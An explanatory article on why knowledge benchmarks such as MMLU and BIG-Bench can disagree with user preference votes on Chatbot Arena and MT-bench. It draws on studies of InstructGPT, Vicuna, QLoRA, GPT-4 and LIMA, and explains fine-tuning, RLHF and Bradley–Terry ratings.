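# Why knowledge benchmarks can miss what users prefer in chat models

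## What do knowledge tests and preference votes each measure?

Developers compare chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, mainly by counting right answers on a fixed set of questions or by asking people which of two answers is better. The two methods can rank models differently. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) observed that users strongly prefer models trained for conversation to the raw models they were built from, but the preferred models do not always score higher on knowledge tests.

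A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of questions whose makers decided the correct answers in advance. *Preference-based evaluation* ranks models by which of their answers people, or a stand-in for people, choose.

### From base model to chat model

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, books and code. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting *base model* has learned much of what its training text contains, but it hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

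*Supervised fine-tuning* changes this by example. The developer collects conversations in which the assistant's side is worth imitating, and goes on training the model to predict the assistant's words from the user's. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, training reduces

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is the same quantity as before, restricted to the answer. Only the text is different, and there is not much of it. LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, learned from about one trillion tokens. Zheng and colleagues turned it into the chat model Vicuna-13B with conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and the largest version of that training took 370 million tokens, less than 0.04% of what the base model had already seen.

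An example answer gives the model one good reply to imitate, but it doesn't show which of two passable replies is better. *Preference optimization* adds that information. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, a person (or another model) picks the best, and further training shifts the model towards answers like those picked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict people's picks by scoring each answer. The chat model then writes many answers, and training pushes it towards those with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the probabilities the model gave them before this stage.

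Some chat models, such as Vicuna, have only supervised fine-tuning, while others also go through preference optimization, which trains them on judgments that one answer is better than another. Votes in a preference-based evaluation take the same form, so these evaluations are closer to how such models learn to chat than any static benchmark is.

### MMLU and BIG-Bench

MMLU is the static benchmark that comes up most often in this debate. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman drives past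 a warning sign and is hurt by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The model must choose whether he can recover damages, and on what ground. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The reported score is the percentage of correct answers on a test portion of 14,079 questions.

On MMLU, online workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts tested in their own fields would score about 89.8%. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 43.9%, with subject scores ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

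Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure the knowledge a model acquires in its original training, before anyone teaches it to chat. They said they chose multiple choice because it is simple to score, while free-form writing is hard to grade and had no standard measure. MMLU therefore doesn't test how well a model explains its answers. This was a sensible trade-off for their purpose, and it only becomes a problem when someone treats an MMLU score as a measure of how good an assistant is overall.

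BIG-Bench tests schooling less and reasoning more, along with many unusual skills. Its 204 tasks came from 450 authors at 132 institutions and cover subjects including physics, logic puzzles, common sense and social bias (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Developers more often report results on a subset, BIG-Bench Hard, which consists of 23 tasks on which no model of the time beat the average human rater. It has 6,511 questions, with up to 250 from each part of a task. In one task the model reads a few lines of drawing code and names the shape they produce, while in others it evaluates a logical expression or detects sarcasm. A program can check every answer, either by its multiple-choice letter or by an exact match.

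Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reported in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that leading models already scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and that developers had stopped including it in their reports. They also noted that eight of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so random guesses are right about half the time, and that some questions have shortcuts. In the drawing task, for example, three line commands always mean a triangle. Their new benchmark replaces each task with a harder, related one, but each question still has one correct answer that a program can recognise.

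### One question, scored two ways

The mathematics part of MMLU includes this question, slightly reworded: if four daps are worth seven yaps, and five yaps are worth three baps, how many daps are worth 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. Since 42 baps are worth 70 yaps, and 70 yaps are worth 40 daps, the answer is C.

In the original procedure of Hendrycks and colleagues, the model never writes out a reply. The scorer builds a prompt that opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five worked examples, each with its options and its correct letter. Then comes the new question with its options, and the prompt breaks off after the word "Answer:". The worked examples matter for a base model in particular, because they set up a pattern for it to continue. At the point where the prompt stops, the model has a raw score, called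 a logit, for every token that might come next. The scorer looks at four of them. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes the usual conversion into probabilities, which for option C is

$$P(C) = \frac{e^{z_C}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C} + e^{z_D}},$$

where $z_A$ to $z_D$ are the logits of the four letters. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that these are 1.0 for A, 0.5 for B, 2.0 for C and 0 for D. The probabilities are then about 21%, 13%, 58% and 8%. C is the highest, so the model gets the point. It would get exactly the same point if C stood at 26% and the other letters just below.

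Kearns notes that a model always gives an answer under this method, because one of the letters always scores highest. Some benchmarks score the text of the options instead of the letters. For example, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an option, so that a short option does not score highest merely because it is short.

In the other common method, the model writes a reply to the question and a program searches the reply for a letter. A chat model might convert baps to yaps and yaps to daps, state that the result is 40, and finish with "the answer is C". The program then finds the C and awards the point. If the reply ends at "40 daps" with no letter, whether it gets the point depends on how strict the search rule is. This method is closer to how people use a chat model. It is also often the only one outsiders can use. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*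 used it for commercial models because their developers do not give access to the probabilities needed for the letter method.

Some evaluations mix these methods. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) presents the five worked examples as a conversation and takes the model's likeliest next token as its answer, comparing the probabilities of the four letters only if that token is not one of them. Such details can change a score substantially. *Look at the Text* (2024) lists a small Gemma chat model at 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probability and 50.8% by written answer.

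Neither method gives credit for the explanation. A clear derivation that ends in C, a bare C, and a muddled derivation that happens to reach C each get one point. Someone who asked the question to understand unit conversion would not rate the three replies equally.

### A vote on Arena

Arena is a public website where anyone can send a prompt to two models at once and vote on the answers. It opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, run by the research organisation LMSYS. It was later renamed LMArena and is now a company. By mid-August 2024, its public log held about 1.8 million votes.

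The visitor types a prompt on any subject, in any language. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that a visitor who cannot decide may keep talking to both models until they prefer one, though conversations in their data averaged only 1.3 turns. The visitor then votes. In the period that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the page had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. It then draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

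Hiding the models' names keeps a company's reputation out of the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from the mode in which visitors pick the two models themselves. In the early data, Chiang and colleagues also discarded conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", since a model that names itself is no longer anonymous. The site paired models of similar strength more often than random pairing would, because extra votes are most informative in those comparisons.

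A choice between two answers gives less information than a mark out of ten, but Chiang and colleagues reasoned that thousands of strangers would never share a grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. Later evidence supports them, because voters' standard for an acceptable answer changed over time while their judgment of which answer was better stayed stable. Chen and colleagues examined 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from the start. But in 2024, among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

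Visitors vote with a single click and don't give a reason. They may prefer an answer for its accuracy, clarity, tone, or layout, or because the other answer refused to help. The site does not check whether the chosen answer is true.

### From votes to a rating

The simplest summary of such votes is the *win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a model's answer is chosen. But a raw win rate depends on the opponents. A middling model that met only weak ones would look excellent. Arena therefore fits a statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each chat model gets one number, its *Bradley–Terry rating*, and the ratings of two models predict how often one will beat the other:

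$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_A - r_B)/400}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two ratings. If they are equal, the power of ten is $10^0 = 1$ and the probability is one half. If A is rated 100 points higher, the exponent is −0.25 and the probability is $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25}) \approx 1/1.562$, or about 64%. A 100-point gap has the same meaning in *RSI Arena* (2026), a later voting project that uses the same scale.

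| Rating gap (A minus B) | $10^{-\text{gap}/400}$ | Expected win rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.866 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.562 | 64% |
| 200 | 0.316 | 76% |

A 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. The 400 and the habit of centring the scale near 1000 both come from chess ratings, and Arena describes its own rescaling as cosmetic. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) listed GPT-4-Turbo, a commercial model and the top model that month, at 1217 and Vicuna-33B, a free model, at 1093. That 124-point gap gives GPT-4-Turbo an expected win rate of 67%, which means losing about one comparison in three to Vicuna-33B if a tie counts as half a loss.

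Arena uses the formula in reverse to calculate ratings from votes. If model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, its odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78, which puts its rating $400 \times \log_{10} 1.78 \approx 100$ points above B's. With many models, software searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. LMSYS first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after every game and so counts recent games more heavily. This suits players who improve, but a model with fixed weights stays the same. In December 2023 LMSYS moved to Bradley–Terry, which counts all votes equally regardless of order and gave steadier ratings.

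LMSYS counted a tie between two models as half a win and half a loss for each, which pulls their ratings together. A tie may not justify this, since two very unequal models can both answer an easy question well. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested ignoring ties when updating the ratings, and the predictions improved by about 1%.

The formula itself relies on a stronger assumption, that the gap between two models' scores determines how often users prefer one to the other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and the formula predicts that A will win 76% of the time, even if users have never compared A and C directly. But users might prefer A's answers to B's, and B's to C's, and still be split between A and C. Chiang and colleagues accept that the formula may not hold exactly, and compute their margins of error with a method that does not require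 it to. Arena also adds terms for length and formatting to the formula, an adjustment known as style control.

The ratings have no natural zero, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would change none of the predictions. A rating of 1217 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another rating. An MMLU score of 86.4% is meaningful on its own because it is the percentage of the test's questions that the model answered correctly.

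Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that picks the better answer or scores each one in place of a person. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether responses are judged against a known answer or by preference. MMLU and BIG-Bench have fixed questions and known answers, while Arena uses fresh questions and preferences. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, to test conversation. Like MMLU, it has fixed questions, but most of them have no answer key.

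| Evaluation | Who writes the questions | What counts as right | What the final number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam and textbook writers; students collected the questions | The letter in the answer key | Percentage of questions correct, with 25% for guessing |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Researchers who contributed tasks | The letter or exact text in the answer key | Percentage correct; the guessing level differs by task |
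| Arena | Visitors, as they use the site | Whichever answer the visitor prefers | A rating whose distance from another model's rating predicts the win rate between them |
| MT-bench with an LLM judge | Researchers, in advance | Whatever the judge model marks highly | Average mark out of ten |

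## What first showed that test scores can miss what users prefer?

The best-known early evidence came from OpenAI in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the base model GPT-3 further to do what its users asked and called the result InstructGPT. They made versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts). They then compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 by asking people which answers they preferred and by running the models on public tests.

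### A small model that people preferred to a large one

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, ranked the model's outputs for RLHF, and later judged the finished models. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's web page for trying out models. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate these prompts with a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. For the final comparison, the researchers used prompts from customers whose requests were not used in training.

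The labelers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model to those from the largest GPT-3 model, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, give or take 3 points.

Part of that lead arose because GPT-3, as a base model, often didn't answer the question. In one example, the prompt was a question about what a list does in a short program. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 does answer it about half the time. To improve GPT-3's results, two of them each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would get it to follow instructions. With the better opening, the share of comparisons that InstructGPT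 won fell from 85% to 71%. Under Arena's rating formula, that cuts the gap roughly in half, from about 300 points to about 155.

On the public tests, the smallest InstructGPT did far worse than the largest GPT-3. These scores come from runs without worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: pick the sensible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 55.2 | 80.7 |
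| SQuADv2: answer from a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 45.5 | 59.9 |
| DROP: answer from a passage, with arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 25.8 | 34.3 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer or translation, with a maximum score of 100. On HellaSwag, the small InstructGPT scored almost the same as the untuned GPT-3 of the same size, which got 54.9. Anyone choosing by these four tests would have picked the large GPT-3, but the labelers preferred the small InstructGPT.

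At 175 billion parameters, the training lowered three of the four scores, a kind of loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an *alignment tax*. Much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT then scored 69.9 on SQuADv2, compared with GPT-3's 69.8, and 33.3 on DROP, compared with 35.3. Some of the loss therefore came from how the model responded to questions without examples, rather than from reduced ability.

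A change in the training gives clearer evidence that preferences don't always follow test scores. With ordinary RLHF, the largest model scored only 43.7 on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test. The researchers then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF stage, which raised the score by about 16 points, to the 59.9 in the table, but labelers' preferences didn't change much.

InstructGPT, which the labelers preferred, also did better than GPT-3 on some fixed-answer tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, it made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The labelers therefore had reasons to prefer it besides tone and layout.

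Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the kind of material that public tests contain. They trained one version on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, and another on a similar collection called T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to customers wanting help with other kinds of tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

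Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the preference for InstructGPT depended on the choice of judges or prompts. The judges had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT may have learned the tastes of those 40 people, but a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data preferred it at about the same rate. Most prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT and might not have suited GPT-3, but the results were much the same on prompts written for GPT-3. Labelers' preferences are still an imperfect measure of users' preferences, because labelers have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

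The study found that people's choices conflicted with scores on tests of reading, common sense and translation. It did not include MMLU, so it left open whether scores on a broad knowledge test would match people's choices more closely.

### The same knowledge question, with a follow-up

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues examined whether MMLU scores can miss what users prefer. They compared LLaMA with Vicuna, the chat model they had made from it. One example in their paper uses an MMLU question about what happens if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. The correct option is that the money supply increases, and the model is told to give only the answer. LLaMA-13B wrote a sentence saying that the Federal Reserve buys bonds to increase the money supply, while Vicuna-13B gave the option and its letter. Both had the right idea, but only Vicuna answered in the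 requested form.

In the next message, the user asks for three examples of how this affects their daily life. LLaMA's answer is a numbered list in which all three items repeat that the money supply increases, and two also mention a lower discount rate. Vicuna's answer has a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. Most people would prefer Vicuna's answer, but an MMLU score can't reflect this because the test includes only the first question.

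Vicuna's answer also wrongly suggests that the purchases may push mortgage rates up. Buying bonds raises their price and tends to lower interest rates. GPT-4, which Zheng and colleagues used as the judge, called the answer accurate. The example illustrates well what MMLU leaves out, but the helpful-looking answer won despite an error that an economics exam would penalise.

The tests also covered several other models built on LLaMA. The "selected" version of Vicuna was trained on about 3,000 of the shared ChatGPT conversations, and the "all" version on the full set. Alpaca was also tuned from LLaMA, using instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated.

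| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA | MT-bench mark (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 0.22 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 0.32 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370 million | 47.1 | 0.32 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 0.30 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-13B (all) | 370 million | 52.1 | 0.35 | 6.39 |

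GPT-4 gave the marks in the last column, averaged over the 160 answers each model wrote. They are not human votes.

The most striking contrast is between LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-7B (selected). LLaMA-13B, the base model, scores almost ten points higher on MMLU (47.0 to 37.3) but less than half as high on MT-bench (2.61 to 5.95). Vicuna-7B (all) is a better match for comparing models with similar knowledge scores, since it scores 47.1 on MMLU, almost the same as LLaMA-13B, and 6.00 on MT-bench. Among base models, MT-bench missed a difference that MMLU showed. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised LLaMA's MMLU score by 11.8 points but slightly lowered its MT-bench score.

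### MMLU did notice some of the training

Zheng and colleagues introduced these results by claiming that benchmarks like MMLU "cannot effectively tell the difference" between chat models and their base models, but their own table doesn't support this in general. Training on all the conversations raised the 7B model's MMLU score from 35.2 to 47.1. That gain of 11.9 points is about the same as the gap between the 7B base model and the 13B one, which has nearly twice as many parameters. The 13B model gained 5.1 points from the training. Scores on TruthfulQA, which also has fixed answers, rose for every tuned model in the table. Later in the paper, they report that fine-tuning on good conversations consistently improved MMLU scores and that more data improved them further.

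The table supports a narrower claim about how much training each measure needs. Training on the 3,000 selected conversations raised the 7B model's MT-bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, which is nearly the whole gain from the full set. On MMLU, it produced 2.1 points of the full set's 11.9-point gain. Someone who looked only at MMLU would conclude that the small set helped slightly and that most of the benefit came from going from 3,000 conversations to the full set, even though that step hardly changed the MT-bench score.

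Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on MT-bench answers from the commercial models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 and the 13B versions of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. The researchers also sampled 3,000 votes from Arena. The models' win rates with human voters closely followed their win rates with GPT-4 as judge, so it is reasonable to trust the order of the three 13B models in the table. Vicuna-7B (selected) was not among the six models, so the most quoted contrast depends on GPT-4's marks. Zheng and colleagues say the small training set taught a style that GPT-4 prefers and that people approximately prefer.

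Arena's early leaderboards report votes by people who chose the prompts. The first, which LMSYS published in May 2023, put Vicuna-13B at the top after about a week of voting. By June, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed ratings from 42,000 votes next to MMLU scores. In the underlying table, which Hugging Face (2023) hosts, the ratings and MMLU scores rank two commercial chat models in opposite orders. Anthropic's Claude-instant-v1 had a rating of 1156 and an MMLU score of 61.3%, while GPT-3.5-turbo had 1130 and 70.0%. The 26-point lead is small and means that voters should pick Claude-instant about 54% of the time. Still, the MMLU scores alone would have suggested a clear lead for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4's MT-bench marks also put GPT-3.5-turbo ahead, by 7.94 to 7.85.

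Comparing Claude-instant with GPT-3.5-turbo is useful because both models had already been trained to act as assistants. The GPT-3 outputs that labelers rejected often weren't attempts to answer, but that can't explain why test scores and user preferences disagree about these two models. However, the models come from different companies and differ in both base model and training, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the disagreement.

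### One base model, eight training sets

In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) had much better control over the cause. The QLoRA method reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a large model by storing the base model's parameters at low precision, leaving them unchanged, and training a small set of additional ones. This let the researchers fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor and train more than a thousand models.

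To study chat models, they fine-tuned LLaMA on eight public training sets. They used supervised fine-tuning for all of them, even those that included human rankings of answers, so that differences between the models would come from the data. They measured each model's MMLU score and gave each model 80 chat prompts. GPT-4 then marked the model's answers and ChatGPT's out of ten. The chat score is the model's mark as a percentage of ChatGPT's. Because GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

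Three of the training sets at the smallest and largest sizes are enough to show the pattern:

| Training set | MMLU, 7B | Chat score, 7B | MMLU, 65B | Chat score, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.1 | – | 63.4 | – |
| FLAN v2 | 44.5 | 44.8% | 63.9 | 48.4% |
| Alpaca | 38.8 | 64.4% | 62.5 | 70.7% |
| OASST1 (the Guanaco models) | 36.6 | 87.0% | 62.2 | 99.3% |

The MMLU ranking is the exact reverse of the chat ranking, including at the two sizes in between. Dettmers and colleagues used 450,000 samples from FLAN v2, a later version of the collection that lost to InstructGPT, and about 9,000 from OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. At 65 billion parameters, training on OASST1 instead of FLAN v2 lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and more than doubled the chat score. Guanaco-7B also got a far higher chat score than the 65B model trained on FLAN v2, although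 it scored 36.6 on MMLU and the larger model scored 63.9.

Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a strong MMLU score does not imply strong chat performance, or vice versa. They were right, but most of the mismatch comes from one training set, FLAN v2, which was built from academic language tasks. Their figures for the 13B models, the only size with chat scores for all eight training sets, give a rank correlation between MMLU and chat of 0.14. (A rank correlation is +1 when two measures put models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.) Without FLAN v2, the correlation is 0.71. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that MMLU predicted chat performance fairly well for models trained on the ordinary instruction sets and very poorly for the one trained on FLAN v2.

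The FLAN result, like the one for Vicuna-7B (selected), comes from GPT-4's grading. The published human ratings cover eight systems, none of them trained on FLAN, but they also differ greatly from MMLU results. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, compared answers to the same 80 prompts, with three people judging each pair. Their votes gave Guanaco-65B a rating of 1023 and Guanaco-7B a rating of 1010, so the larger model would be expected to win 52% of the time. The two are 25.6 points apart on MMLU. The workers also rated Guanaco-7B 94 points above ChatGPT.

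I would be wrong to read much into Guanaco-7B's exact place, however.

Eighty prompts is a small sample. The same workers also ranked Guanaco-7B above the 13B and 33B versions, which is hard to explain unless the result was due to chance or the prompts were too easy to separate the models. When GPT-4 was the judge, Guanaco-7B came last of the eight models.

### GPT-4's exams before and after RLHF

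The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4's multiple-choice scores before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The comparison covers 28 exams or parts of exams, including the LSAT for law school applicants, the SAT, and three levels of sommelier theory. The base model averaged 73.7%, and the version after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from its training before RLHF.

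Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. AP Chemistry, an exam for American high school students, rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Many of the exams are short. AP Microeconomics had 30 questions, so its 13-point fall means four more wrong answers. The longest exam, a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. The average gives every exam the same weight regardless of length, so its 0.3-point rise doesn't show that RLHF made the model better at exams.

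OpenAI limited this comparison to multiple-choice questions. Free-response questions require the model to follow an instruction and write an answer, and OpenAI acknowledges in the report that its procedure probably favoured the RLHF version on those questions. Leaving them out also removes the part of an exam most like a conversation.

The GPT-4 report doesn't include labelers' preferences between the base model and the RLHF version, so it supplies only the test-score half of the contrast that Ouyang and colleagues drew. It does compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Labelers who didn't know which model was which preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. GPT-4 also scored higher on MMLU, 86.4% to 70.0%, so the model with the higher test score was also the one labelers preferred. OpenAI measured that 86.4% on the base model, before RLHF. Zheng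 and colleagues list the same figure beside the chat model's MT-bench score of 8.99, so their GPT-4 entry combines results from two versions of the model. This probably makes little difference, because the exam average changed so little after RLHF.

There is much less early evidence that BIG-Bench misses what users prefer. Ouyang and colleagues did not test on it, and Zheng and colleagues' table and the QLoRA comparison of training sets both omit it. OpenAI left it out of the GPT-4 results after discovering that parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. None of these studies compares a base model with its chat version on BIG-Bench Hard, so their case against static benchmarks applies mainly to MMLU and to older tests of reading, translation and common sense.

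## Why does fine-tuning change users' votes more than knowledge scores?

Fine-tuning changes users' votes more than knowledge scores for several reasons, and how much each matters depends on the training data and how the test is run.

### Most knowledge comes from pretraining

A model learns most of what MMLU tests in pretraining, its original training to predict text. Fine-tuning uses far less text. The smallest set of conversations Zheng and colleagues used had 4.8 million tokens, while LLaMA-7B was pretrained on about 200,000 times as many. A few thousand conversations can't teach MMLU's 57 subjects, but they give the model thousands of examples of what an answer looks like.

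In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little fine-tuning a chat model needs. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference optimization. Most of the examples came from wikiHow and from forums such as Stack Exchange, and the researchers wrote 200 in the voice of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

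Zhou and colleagues argued for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which says that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. If this is right, fine-tuning barely changes MMLU scores because it adds little knowledge. Users still notice the difference because the format makes the model's knowledge usable.

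Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this more directly by comparing models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 prompts. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model chose next. That token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens outside the top three were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's top choices already included the breed (Chihuahua) and its weight and length.

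This is good evidence that the base model has the facts, but weaker evidence that the two models behave alike, because the base model was always continuing the chat model's words. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", even a base model will probably answer the question. On its own, it might have written another question instead. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start of answers, where a few different tokens can change the rest of the answer.

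The main criticism of the hypothesis is that its early support came from chat prompts and preference judgments. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. When they asked GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which answers to these problems it preferred, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%.

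No people voted in that comparison, and the judge did better on a second task, preferring the more accurate model by 57% to 20% on questions that required combining several facts. Still, the mathematics result is a reason to be careful about using preference judgments to show that fine-tuning adds no ability. Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. About 100 examples were enough to fix most of the formatting errors that fine-tuning could fix, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

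Part of this dispute is about words, since the LIMA paper doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

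Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ a program that can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples, or a small set of extra parameters. A short program means the model already had most of what the task requires. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported the shortest they found.

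The base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without help, but a program of only 4,358 bits, about as much information as 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching the best possible score took more, about 5 million bits for the 7B version of Olmo 3. After that model's full fine-tuning, programs longer than 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and fine-tuning makes it easy to reach. I think this is the most defensible version of the hypothesis, and it explains why users care so much about fine-tuning, since someone who types one line into a chat window supplies very little of the program a base model needs.

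### The test prompt supplies what fine-tuning teaches

An MMLU prompt, by contrast, supplies much of it. For example, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested base and chat models on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, with prompts that included the question of which cartoon title character has a friend called Captain Haddock.

In the test, the base model first sees five other quiz questions, each followed by a short answer such as "Tokyo, Japan". The Haddock question comes last, and the prompt stops after "A:". The examples establish the format, so a model trained on text about Tintin will probably continue with his name. In MMLU's format, the question would list four characters, and the model would only have to give the right letter the highest probability.

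In a chat, the user types only the question. Lin and colleagues report that base models then tend to repeat the question, invent more questions, add background, or give an incoherent or not very helpful answer. Even a base model that answers "Tintin" may go on to write another quiz question. After a good answer, the user might ask which of the books to give a nine-year-old, and the model has to use the earlier messages to work out which books the user means, pick one and give a reason.

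| What the model has to do | In the test | In a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Know that the answer is Tintin | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise that someone wants an answer | The worked examples make it clear | Yes |
| Choose a suitable length and form | The examples or the four letters settle it | Yes |
| Stop at the right point | The scorer needs only the letter or short answer | Yes |
| Handle a follow-up question | There is none | Yes |

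The knowledge test depends heavily on just the first row, which is the only one about knowledge. Fine-tuning mostly helps with the other four.

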